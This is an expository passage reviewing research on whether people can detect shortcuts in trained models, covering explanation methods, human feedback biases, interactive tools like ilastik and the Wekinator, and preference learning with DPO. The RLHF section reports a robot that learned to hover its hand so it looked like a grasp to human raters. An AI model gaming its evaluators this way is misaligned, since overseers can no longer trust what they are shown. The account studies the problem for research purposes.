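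The warning was not enough by itself either. People who received it but saw only predictions rated the shortcut networks 4, higher than they rated the normal ones. Concept scores may have worked better because they give a number for a specific suspected shortcut, while someone looking at a heat map has to decide whether the bright patch matters. But someone has to think of the tag and collect images of it before TCAV can score it. It is also unclear from the ratings whether people who gave low scores had identified the shortcut or just felt uneasy about the network.

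### A classifier in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more evidence of shortcuts than these results suggest. They first criticized the measures, using simple pictures of hearts and ovals with a stripe as the shortcut. They compared ideal heat maps, which highlight the stripe only if the network uses it, with maps of pure noise. On the known-shortcut measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. The measure is hard to interpret if it barely separates a perfect explanation from a meaningless one. However, the result depends on the pictures, since Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between their own random images.

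Their alternative replaces the person with a second classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, each from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, labeled by kind, and then tested whether it could tell which kind had produced each explanation from the remaining 60 networks. The classifier's accuracy on this test is the explainer divergence score, and random guessing would score 0.5.

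The idea comes from information theory. When the two kinds of network are equally common, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

1 − *D*,

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. *D* is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their classifiers seldom came close enough to the lowest loss for it to be a good estimate of *D*. The new score separated the artificial maps clearly, with 0.82 for the ideal ones and 0.51 for noise. Even the ideal maps could not reach 1, because a picture from another class without a stripe reveals nothing about whether the network uses stripes.

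They then tested real explanation methods on two collections of computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the shortcut.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with maps of shortcut-free images from another class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person. They suggest that learning a shortcut for one class changes how a network processes the others.

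The reply shows that the evidence exists, but it does not help the engineer with the knee X-rays. The classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on the shortcut was known. To build one for her own network, the engineer would have to know the shortcut and train many networks with and without it, and then she could use a network that doesn't rely on it. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each shortcut, but detecting an unknown one would require a classifier that recognizes shortcuts absent from its training data. According to both papers, explanations can contain signs of a shortcut that people miss.

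### Moving boxes onto faces

People seem to judge explanations much better when they know what a right one looks like. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 713 people, who believed they were correcting a face detector that did not exist. The researchers heavily blurred photographs that each contained one face, and drew a box on each to represent the region the detector had supposedly based its decision on. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face, but could not resize it.

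In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images. The box was exactly right on 24, covered a quarter of the face on eight, and missed the face entirely on the other eight. The researchers varied when the errors came. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

Feedback accuracy was the share of the face inside the participant's final box. It averaged 0.76, 0.75 and 0.76 in the three groups, so the order of the errors made almost no difference. Image difficulty mattered far more, with accuracy of 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on hard ones.

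On both easy and hard images, the original boxes covered an average of 65% of the face, because of every 20 boxes, 12 covered the whole face, 4 covered a quarter of it and 4 covered none. People improved these boxes considerably on easy images but made them slightly worse on hard ones. They moved many wrong boxes closer to the face, but they also moved right ones away. On hard images with a right box, their final box covered only 67% of the face, when pressing "Confirm" would have given 100%. A model that learned from this feedback would have received good corrections for the easy images but, on average, none of any value for the hard ones.

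Agreement with the detector, measured by how much of its box the participant's final box covered, averaged 0.80 for right boxes and 0.18 for wrong ones. A participant who corrected every wrong box perfectly would have scored about 0.13, since half of these boxes covered a quarter of the face. People were therefore not simply accepting the detector's boxes. The order in which errors appeared had its clearest effect, though a small one, on hard images with wrong boxes, where agreement was 0.19 among people who saw most of the errors early and 0.24 in the other two groups. Early errors seem to have made people a little more skeptical when they were unsure.

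In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images and heard in between that the model had been updated. In the first session, the boxes were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. In the second, everyone saw the same images and boxes. Accuracy in the second session was 0.78 in all three groups, and agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.63. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update. In both experiments, the order of the errors did not affect how accurate or trustworthy people thought the detector was.

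### Trust and first impressions

Earlier experiments gave more cause for concern. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system succeed early formed a more accurate mental model of it, but relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Those who saw its errors early underestimated it. Pesenti and colleagues point out that these participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct the system. Deciding where the box belongs may protect people from over-reliance, because they have to look for the face themselves, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

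Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) also used a simulated face detector, with clear photographs, in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. Their 153 participants each reviewed 90 images in three rounds, and the detector was wrong on 18 of them. Some participants corrected the errors by removing and drawing boxes, and learned that the system would use their corrections during a 45-second pause after each round. The others only marked each result as right or wrong. The detector's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%, depending on the group.

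The people who made corrections thought the detector was less accurate and trusted it less, even when it appeared to improve. The researchers had expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their feedback. They suggest that correcting an error takes more effort than approving a right answer, so errors are easier to remember. The effects were small. Feedback accounted for about 4% of the variation in estimated accuracy and 5% of the variation in trust.

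The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed would happen to their answers. The same researchers separated these factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, which combined part of the original data with new participants. Believing that the system was updating made no significant difference. Making corrections did not significantly affect trust either, and its effect on estimated accuracy narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The only remaining effect was that people who made corrections were more likely to think the detector had become worse. The claim in the paper's abstract that feedback lowered trust is stronger than these results support.

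Two further experiments in the paper, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. To give it faults that people could correct, the researchers made it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history rather than computer science. Some participants rewrote the lists of words, others only corrected the predicted subject and rated the lists, and a third group gave feedback they knew the program would not use. The kind of feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy.

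Students in all the groups thought the program improved from round to round, although it was right 80% of the time throughout. They also rated its lists of words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. Hope that their feedback was working cannot fully explain this, because the students who expected no update saw the same improvement. The researchers suggest that people gradually adjusted their own ideas to the program's reasoning. This is a serious problem for a radiologist who wants to confirm that a correction worked. After an hour, an unchanged model may look better to her because she has become used to it.

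### Knowing what the right evidence looks like

People mark errors well when they can compare an explanation with something they already know, but they tend to miss shortcuts they do not suspect. In the face experiments, everyone knew beforehand that the box should be on the face, so a box anywhere else was an error, whatever its cause. Someone judging a dog classifier also knows what a dog looks like, but unless she suspects that stripes affect the classifier, she has no particular reason to look for a map of a striped photograph or to add stripes to the list of concepts.

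*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 people checked step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems and tried to identify the wrong step. Most of the solutions contained a planted error. Participants succeeded 73.5% of the time when the solution was plain text and 85.6% when it was an interactive diagram with a node for each quantity. They took 65 seconds per problem with the text and 58 with the diagram. They knew that there might be an error and could check every step with arithmetic. The experiment tested whether people can find a mistake in the written reasoning, but not whether a language model actually used that reasoning to reach its answer.

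The contrast comes mostly from comparing different experiments, whose tasks were not equally hard. Moving a box requires judging one image, while recommending a network requires judging how it would do on all the images it might be given. A box also has sharp edges, unlike a heat map, and Honeycutt and colleagues concede that a box around a face is more a part of the detector's answer than an explanation of it. The wrong boxes also didn't follow a misleading pattern, as a shortcut does, and a shortcut is harder to catch because it usually coincides with the right answer.

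Adebayo and colleagues did vary suspicion within a single experiment. Among people who saw explanations, the warning led only those with concept scores to reject the shortcut networks, so suspicion alone was not enough. A radiologist who suspects tags therefore also needs an explanation she can interpret, unless she tests the model directly on altered X-rays.

### When the model chooses what the person sees

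A program that picks the examples for a person to label also influences her opinion of the model. Because active learning favors uncertain cases, it seldom shows her the ones on which the model is confident and wrong. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, call the resulting distortion narrative bias. In their experiments, they measure it as

narrative bias = (*F*1 on the examples shown) − (*F*1 on the test set),

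so a positive value means that the model looks better than it is.

Suppose the tag model in the invented hospital gives patients with a clear tag a 97% probability of illness and patients without a tag 3%, but gives intermediate probabilities for 40 X-rays with smudged tags. The model selects those 40 for the radiologist to label, and she labels them all correctly. Most of these patients are ill, so the model learns that a smudged tag means illness too. She sees its answers improve because it has become better at reading tags. It never selects the 100 patients whose tags are misleading, because its predictions for them are as confident as for anyone else.

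Popordanoska and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data with 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 separate clusters. After 140 queries, a program that queried points it was uncertain about was still selecting them from the clusters it had already found and not from the rest. Averaged over the run, its *F*1 on the test set was 0.52, but the queried points made it look 0.34 higher.

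On ordinary data, the bias usually went the other way. Asking about uncertain examples made the model look worse than it was on 12 of the 15 real datasets, which makes sense because uncertain examples are harder. When the researchers changed the labels of some clusters to create confident mistakes and penalized these mistakes more heavily, the model looked better than it was on all 15. Active learning therefore makes a model look better than it is when the model makes many confident mistakes, which is when a person most needs a warning.

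They propose showing the person a summary of the whole model and letting her choose the examples. The program fits a decision tree to the model's predictions and presents it as a set of rules, usually 5 to 30. She looks for a wrong rule and supplies a counterexample. On the artificial data, this raised *F*1 to 0.70. The narrative bias fell to −0.69, but the method almost guarantees a low value because the simulated user deliberately picked cases that the model got wrong, so the result does not show that a real user would form an accurate opinion. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right that people remember the errors they correct, a user who sees little except errors may come to trust the model too little.

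These tests used a simulated user instead of people. The simulated user usually picked the worst rule, though the results were similar when it did so less reliably. A real user would have to reread the whole set of rules after each round of training.

The rules also limit what she can correct. Popordanoska and colleagues let *h* be the trained model, *h*\* the intended one, and *g* and *g*\* the rules that summarize them. If *L* is the share of cases on which two of these disagree, then

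*L*(*h*, *h*\*) ≤ *L*(*h*, *g*) + *L*(*g*, *g*\*) + *L*(*g*\*, *h*\*).

A perfect teacher can reduce the middle term to zero but cannot see the other two. If a summary can differ from its model on up to 5% of cases, the finished model may still be wrong on 10% of cases, and a shortcut that matters only in those cases would never appear in the rules. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, with the program choosing most of the examples and the person sometimes asking for the rules.

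### Counting the same data twice

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, warn of another hazard when a program shows a user statistics from the training data before asking for her opinion. She may repeat a chance pattern she has just seen, and the program then counts her answer as new evidence for the pattern, although both came from the same data.

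For example, a program that predicts ratings from product reviews might find that reviews containing "Tuesday" are unusually favorable. With only a few such reviews, this is probably a coincidence. The program tells the user that, based on the data, there is an 80% chance that the word matters, and asks for her estimate. She would have said 60% on her own, but after seeing the program's figure she says 70%. If the program then combines her 70% with its own 80% as if they were independent, it counts part of its own evidence twice. The odds that "Tuesday" matters become 4 × 2.33, or about 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. With her original 60%, the odds would have been 6 to 1, or about 86%.

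Daee and colleagues' solution is to model the user. They assume she combines what she has seen with what she already knew in a simple rational way, and work backward from her answer to estimate her own knowledge. In the example, if she gave equal weight to both, the program would recover her 60% from the 80% it had shown and the 70% she answered. In an experiment with 48 people who judged how relevant words were to the ratings of reviews, this correction improved the program's predictions. The correction depends on the assumption about how people combine information, and a user who simply copies the number on the screen would look like someone who independently agrees with it.

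People do not always accept what a model shows them. In the EluciDebug experiment, participants removed most of the program's original words. But an odd word in an email about hockey is easier to reject than an unfamiliar measurement in a medical record, about which the user may have no firm opinion. Asking for the user's opinion before showing her the statistics would keep them from influencing it, without requiring a model of the user. This is awkward in interactive machine learning, however, because after the first cycle she has already seen what the model learned from the data.

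## Reports and surveys of interactive systems in use

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew what was wrong with the model because they had planted the fault. People who train a model for their own work do not know its faults in advance, so reports from practice can show whether anyone finds a fault that nobody planted. These reports are usually weaker evidence that the correction worked, because the people involved seldom have test data they know to be free of the fault.

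### The agar under the sugar beet leaves

Schramowski and colleagues developed their penalty on heat maps for a real problem in plant research. They wanted a network to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from those infected with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease that destroys the leaves. The team sprayed plants with spores, cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed them on five consecutive days. Discs from untreated plants were the healthy group. The camera recorded many narrow bands of light, including some beyond the visible range. One network learned from these hyperspectral images and another from ordinary color images made from the same data.

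The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, where guessing gives 50%. The score seemed suspiciously high, since only about half of the infected leaves had visible spots. The researchers computed heat maps for the test images and grouped similar maps together. For healthy leaves, the maps highlighted the leaf. For infected leaves, they highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, so the network could have used it to detect infection.

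A plant biologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image and retrained both networks with the penalty. They had no test images without the difference in the agar, so they made some by giving every hyperspectral image the same uniform background.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
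|---|---|---|
| Color, original | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected hyperspectral network's maps highlighted the leaf and often the individual spots. The color network never completely stopped using the background, although the researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000.

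The new maps are weak evidence, because the penalty acted on the maps themselves and the researchers chose its strength by looking at them. The uniform backgrounds are a better test, because a network can beat guessing only by using the leaf when every image has the same background. The uncorrected network scored 81% on one version, so it had already learned a good deal about leaves, and the correction added only six points. The gain was much larger on the other version, but the background there was an average of whole images, which mixes leaf and agar into a color that neither network had seen as a background. Part of that gain may therefore reflect how the networks react to unfamiliar backgrounds.

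The leaf itself could contain another shortcut. After spraying the plants, the team kept them in plastic bags at full humidity for 48 hours, but the paper describes the healthy plants only as untreated. If the healthy plants were not bagged too, the network could be detecting the effects of humidity on the leaf. Testing the network on plants that had been bagged without spores would reveal this, whereas the mask or a uniform background would not.

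The case also involved less interaction than the method's name suggests. The biologist supplied one rule, and the researchers call the exchange simulated. She could confidently rule out the agar but could not confirm what the network used on leaves without spots. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that early in the disease, not even an expert knows what a valid explanation looks like.

### Painting on microscope images

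Biologists use a free program called ilastik to measure structures in microscope images. The user paints, checks and repaints as in Crayons, but she also chooses which properties the program computes for each pixel, such as color, edges and texture. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by vote. Once she has finished training it, she can run it on hundreds of other images without further work.

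*Pixel Classification*, a page of ilastik's manual, advises users to keep painting "until you see no more errors" or the predictions stop improving. The program also estimates the error for different sets of properties by testing each tree on painted pixels it was not trained on. The developers warn that this estimate is too optimistic. Neighboring pixels from the same stroke are nearly identical, so a tree trained on one has practically been trained on the other. The estimate also doesn't measure the error on images the user has not painted on.

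*QUINT* (2019), a method for measuring features in slices of rodent brain, used about every sixth slice for training, which makes it less likely that the classifier fits only one part of the brain. Scientists painted on each of these slices in turn until the predictions looked good on all of them, and then ran the classifier on the whole series. They also found a fault that more painting could not fix. Long stained streaks at the edges of slices looked like the round protein deposits they wanted to measure, so they trained a second classifier to separate the two by size and shape.

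*Visualization and Quantification of Post-stroke Neural Connectivity and Neuroinflammation* (2019), a study of mouse brains after a stroke, reports a stricter check. Three observers who had not trained the classifier chose random regions of a million pixels each and marked the cells and the damaged tissue by hand. The classifier wrongly marked 0.008% of the other pixels as immune cells and 0.10% as stroke damage. The sampling formula requires random regions and independent judges, which inspection by the person who trained the classifier does not provide.

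Such small error rates can still mislead when the target is rare. If immune cells covered 0.01% of a region of a million pixels, they would take up 100 pixels, and an error rate of 0.008% would add about 80 false ones. Interpreting the rate therefore requires knowing how much of the image the cells actually cover.

The amount of painting also varies with the task. *Benchmarking Machine Learning and Automated Image Analysis for Organelle Quantification* (2026) used ilastik to find structures inside cells. The scientists used ten annotated images for fat droplets but 54 for mitochondria in one kind of image, where the mitochondria form complicated networks.

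Another possible check is to have several people train classifiers separately. Mattern, Freischmidt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducible Semi-Automated Quantification of Vascularization in Bone Sections*, using a similar program, Trainable Weka Segmentation. For their research on bone healing, they wanted to measure the share of a stained slice of rat bone that blood vessels occupy. Three investigators each trained a classifier until the result looked right to them. The average shares were 6.06%, 6.02% and 6.07%. The classifiers' measurements of the same slice typically varied by about 2%, compared with 14% between two people who outlined the vessels by hand.

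However, the classifiers consistently found less vessel area than people did. The difference averaged 1.24 percentage points, or about a sixth of the area people had marked. People may draw their outlines slightly too wide, or the classifiers may miss faint capillaries. Mattern and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measurement that could settle the question.

Agreement among the classifiers does not show that they learned what people intended either. If three radiologists each trained a model on X-rays from the invented hospital, all three models could rely on the tag and agree on every patient. The investigators in the bone study had also learned the procedure together, with two of them teaching the third, and Mattern and colleagues do not expect the same agreement among beginners. They advise users to inspect new images whenever the staining or the microscope changes,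 and to retrain if necessary.

### The cellist's bow

Unlike a radiologist, a musician can check a model by producing a new test case whenever she wants one. The Wekinator is a program for training instruments and other systems that respond to gestures. The user makes a gesture in front of a camera or with a sensor, tells the program which sound or label should go with it, and repeats this for other gestures. Training takes a few seconds, and then she can move and hear or see how the model responds.

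*Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) reports observations of seven composers over ten weekly meetings, 21 students working on a course assignment, and a professional cellist whose bow contained motion sensors. The cellist trained eight classifiers for properties of her playing, such as the bow's speed and direction.

Users of the program could judge a model by trying it out or by cross-validation, in which the program sets aside some of the training examples, trains on the rest, tests the model on those it set aside, and repeats this until it has tested every example once. The students tried their models out 4.8 times per task on average and used cross-validation once. The composers never used it. The five students who commented on their use of cross-validation regarded a high score as reliable evidence of a good model.

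The cellist's work shows that a classifier with a higher cross-validation score may not be better for its user. She rated every version of every classifier from 1 to 10 after playing with it, and Fiebrink and colleagues later compared her ratings with the scores. Among the six tasks with at least three versions, her ratings tended to rise with the scores in two (correlations of 0.65 and 0.93) and fall in the other four (correlations between −0.44 and −0.74).

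Correlations from so few versions are very rough, but flaws in her training examples help explain the mismatch. In one early set, she had given every example of one class the wrong label. The set was easy to learn, so the model scored well even though it was useless. In other tasks, she had probably changed something else along with the movement she meant to teach, such as the string she was playing on, and the model had learned to recognize that instead. The examples set aside for cross-validation contained the same coincidence, so cross-validation could not detect it. She discovered the problems by playing, corrected the examples, and eventually gave a 10 to a model for each of these four tasks.

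In this case a user detected an unintended concept, corrected it and checked the result herself. The evidence is one person's ratings, and Fiebrink and colleagues inferred the role of the string afterward. But her check was a good one, because she knew the right answer for every stroke she played and could vary the string, speed and position at will. She would also be using the classifiers herself, so she knew what they would have to handle. The radiologist could not do the same, because it would require finding ill patients without tags whenever a test needed them.

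The experience also changed how she chose training examples. For properties she knew to be easy, she began to vary the string, speed and bow position so that the model could not rely on any of them. For harder properties, she first kept the string and speed constant. This also prevents the model from relying on them, but it leaves the model without examples from other strings.

### When the goal changes

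Twelve of the 21 students changed their minds about which gestures to use, some because the model had failed on their first choice and others because it did something useful that they had not expected. Two more students and most of the composers had no fixed gestures in mind and chose them by exploring what the model did. Composers often valued a model because it surprised them. The cellist changed her playing after one classifier kept confusing two bouncing bow strokes, ricochet and spiccato. She realized that her spiccato was too similar to ricochet, and when she improved it, both the classifier and the sound got better.

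This makes it hard to say whether a model has learned what its user intended. Suppose a student wants to play a drum by waving and a bell by keeping her hand still. She happens to hold her hand higher when she waves, and the model learns to respond to height. She notices that raising her hand works reliably and decides to play the drum that way. The model now does everything she wants, but it has not learned to recognize waving. It has learned the intended concept only if that means her final goal rather than her original one.

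She could measure how much of the increase in agreement came from the model improving and how much from her changing her mind by labeling the same 100 recorded gestures before and after the session. Suppose the first model agrees with 60 of her original labels, and the finished model agrees with 75 of the original labels and 95 of the new ones. Of the 35-point increase, 15 points would come from changes in the model and 20 from changes in her labels.

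These numbers would not show whether a user's new goal was better than her old one. Someone designing a musical instrument can decide that for herself. But whether a plant is infected doesn't depend on what the biologist thinks, so if the model persuades her to change a label, she needs evidence from outside the session, such as a laboratory test for the fungus.

Boukhelifa and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, say this mutual adaptation is one of the main reasons such systems are hard to evaluate. They recommend studying both how the algorithm behaves and how useful people find the system. In the student's case, she would have said that the instrument worked, even though the model would have failed on a quarter of the gestures in a test on the original labels.

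### How far the reports generalize

*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) reviewed 52 papers on interactive visual tools meant to help people understand and improve models. Most of the papers aimed at a concrete improvement to a model or its data, but more often than not, the researchers did not directly test whether the improvement had happened. For example, an expert might look at a display and conclude that a network was confusing two classes because of their backgrounds, and the researchers would count this as a success without retraining the network. The review included only papers with clear design goals and some form of evaluation, so the wider literature may well be weaker.

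They also found that the same few experts often helped to design a tool and then evaluated it. Only five of the 52 papers involved both machine-learning experts and experts in the subject. Having both was important in the sugar beet study, where the machine-learning experts knew how to produce the maps and the subject experts knew that agar has nothing to do with disease. Many of the papers used datasets such as handwritten digits. People already know what digits look like, so a tool that works on them may be much less helpful with unfamiliar data. Many tools also relied on explanation methods that are not guaranteed to be faithful to the model.

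Sperrle and colleagues published a broader survey in 2021 of 71 papers on how researchers evaluate machine learning with people. According to Subramonyam and Hullman, the styles of evaluation differed widely, and nearly half of the papers studied explanations in laboratory settings. Results from such different studies are difficult to combine into an estimate of how often people succeed.

The cases above share some of these weaknesses. Schramowski and colleagues collected the leaf images, adapted the penalty and judged the resulting maps themselves. Fiebrink and colleagues developed the Wekinator and worked closely with the cellist. Their students agreed strongly that the models had learned what they wanted (an average of 4.6 out of 5), but the work was a course assignment, and more than half had changed what they wanted along the way.

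More fundamentally, people can only report the faults they notice. If ten laboratories had trained networks on leaves on agar and nine had published the 99% accuracy without looking further, the literature would contain one report of a shortcut and nine reports of accurate classifiers. Reports from practice therefore show that people can find unexpected shortcuts, but not how often they do.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

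Sometimes a person can watch a model closely throughout training and still approve the wrong behavior. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without telling them the goal. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that comes closer to what she wants. From many such choices, a network called a reward model learns to give each moment of behavior a score. If the scores in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the probability that she prefers the first is taken to be

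e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

If the scores for two clips of a robot total 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's actual choices. Meanwhile, the robot learns by trial and error to earn the highest score it can, and its new behavior supplies the next clips to compare. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

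OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of an object, which looked like a grasp on camera.

The method can produce this result even if the person answers every question honestly. Suppose a grasp and a hand hovering in front of the object look the same to the camera. The person has no reason to prefer either clip, and if she marks them as equally good, training gives them equal scores. The robot then gets no higher score for closing its hand on the object, and hovering is probably easier to learn. More comparisons from the same camera would not change this, just as more X-rays from the same hospital would not expose the tag model.

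OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Their later choices could then teach the robot the difference between a real grasp and a false one. The post does not report how often the false grasp occurred or how often the robot grasped properly afterward. In a simulation, the developers could have measured both without relying on human judgment, by moving the hand away and recording whether the object moved with it.

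The clips can also limit what people can teach. In the video game Q*bert, the player came close to the performance of ordinary training when a program that knew the true score answered the comparisons, but it never got past the first level when people answered them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to judge.

They also found that feedback has to continue during training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the player moved on to behavior that nobody had rated. In the table-tennis game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. A person who is still giving feedback can notice this and prefer a clip in which the player scores. Continued feedback could not have corrected the false grasp, because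 it looked successful from the camera's position.

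## Case studies of what language models learn from preference data

Developers of language models rely on the same kind of judgment that people made when they compared clips of the robot's hand. They collect preference data, in which each prompt comes with two answers, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. They use these pairs late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. A pair does not record why the chosen answer was better. If that answer is more accurate but also longer and full of bold type, the model may learn to produce accurate answers, long answers or bold type.

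### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model that Christiano and colleagues trained on people's choices. It uses a mathematical result about training that raises a reward *r* while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability *π*₀(*y*|*x*), the best model under this penalty is

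*π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*),

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. Solving for *r* shows that the reward of an answer equals *β* log(*π*/*π*₀), plus an amount that is the same for every answer to that prompt and so cancels out when two answers compete. Putting this into Christiano and colleagues' formula for choices gives the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer *y*⁺ to the rejected answer *y*⁻:

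1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)), with *m* = *β* [ log(*π*(*y*⁺|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(*π*(*y*⁻|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ].

Training adjusts the model to make this probability high across all the pairs. Suppose the chosen answer becomes twice as likely as at the start and the rejected answer half as likely. The ratio of their probabilities has then grown fourfold. With *β* = 0.5, the predicted odds are 4^0.5, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

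Anything that makes chosen answers more likely than rejected ones will raise this number. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, some of which the developers never meant to reward. Bold type could be one of these unintended concepts, which would make it the same kind of shortcut as the hospital tag.

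### Why reading the pairs is not enough

Bhalla and colleagues mostly studied Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo language models. Reading it at one minute per pair would take more than 4,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Reading a sample would miss a lot, because many of the groups of prompts that turned out to matter each made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. A person who reads 300 random pairs has only a 26% chance of seeing any from a given group of that size.

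Even a patient reader would have trouble spotting the pattern, because the two answers in a pair differ in many ways at once. A single chosen answer with a web link in it looks unremarkable. The reader would have to compare many pairs to find that the links are nearly always in the chosen answer, and she would only check for that if she already suspected links.

### Comparing the model's concepts on chosen and rejected answers

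Bhalla and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks. Their method looks for patterns in the pairs by recording how a model responds to them internally before it trains on them:

1. They take a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, in most experiments Llama-3.1-8B, and train a sparse autoencoder on one of its inner layers. This is a second network that rewrites the layer's long list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a large stock. A feature often responds to something a person can recognize, such as a refusal or a passage of scripture.
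2. They run both answers in every pair through the model and record how often each feature responds to each answer.
3. They group features that tend to respond together, because an autoencoder can split one behavior among many narrow features.
4. They group pairs whose answers have similar content, ignoring which answer was chosen.
5. For every combination of a group of pairs and a group of features, they calculate whether the features favor the chosen answers.
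6. A language model describes each group in words. The user browses the strongest combinations and opens the pairs behind them.

Step 5 uses two formulas. Let *R* be a group of features, and let *c* and *r* be how often one of these features responds to the chosen and the rejected answer in a pair. The score of the pair is

*u* = (1/|*R*|) Σ ( 1{*c* > *τ*} − 1{*r* > *τ*} ),

where the sum runs over the features in *R*, *τ* is a small threshold, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. For a group of pairs *B*, the method then computes

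*Δ* = (average *u* inside *B*) − (average *u* outside *B*).

For example, four features might respond to refusals. If the rejected answer in a pair triggers three of them and the chosen answer triggers none, *u* is −0.75. If *u* averages −0.60 among pairs about crime fiction and +0.05 among the other pairs, *Δ* is −0.65. The user would predict that training on these pairs will make the model refuse less often when a request mentions fiction, and she can read the pairs to see why.

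Subtracting the outside average is useful because chosen answers tend to be longer and so trigger more features of every kind. But it also hides any shortcut that runs evenly through the whole dataset. If chosen answers contained more bold type to the same degree everywhere, *Δ* for bold type would be zero in every group, and the user would have to look at the plain average of *u* to find the shortcut.

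A second version of the method groups the pairs by their prompts instead of their answers. Unlike an overall count of refusals, it can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), which announced the method, says that its predictions hold up "at R² = 0.9 against what the model actually learns". To obtain this figure, Bhalla and colleagues collected the model's answers to prompts from Dolci before and after DPO and measured how much more or less common each group of features had become. They then compared these changes with the ones they had predicted from the preference pairs. An R² of 0.9 means that a straight line relating predicted to observed changes accounts for 90% of the variation in the observed changes.

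This strong result is better evidence than a reassuring attribution map, because the training run could have proved the predictions wrong. But the 90% figure describes groups of features, so it does not mean that the method foresees 90% of unwanted behaviors. A user still depends on a language model's description to know what behavior a group stands for, and the figure would barely fall if a rare group changed unexpectedly. The prompts also came from the same dataset as the pairs, much as the test images in the invented hospital came from the same wards as the training images.

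The 0.9 figure comes from the version that groups pairs by their answers. The version that groups them by prompt reached only 0.58. The announcement omits this figure, although most of its more surprising examples came from the prompt version. Bhalla and colleagues consider the lower figure unsurprising, since a group with 0.1% of the data may be too small to change the model noticeably.

### Four ways to keep a model from learning a concept

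After finding an unwanted concept, the user can remove the pairs or individual words that express it. Bhalla and colleagues also describe three methods that keep the data but account for the concept, so that the model is less likely to learn it.

Reward shaping subtracts the concept's score *s* from the reward:

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *λs*(*x*, *y*).

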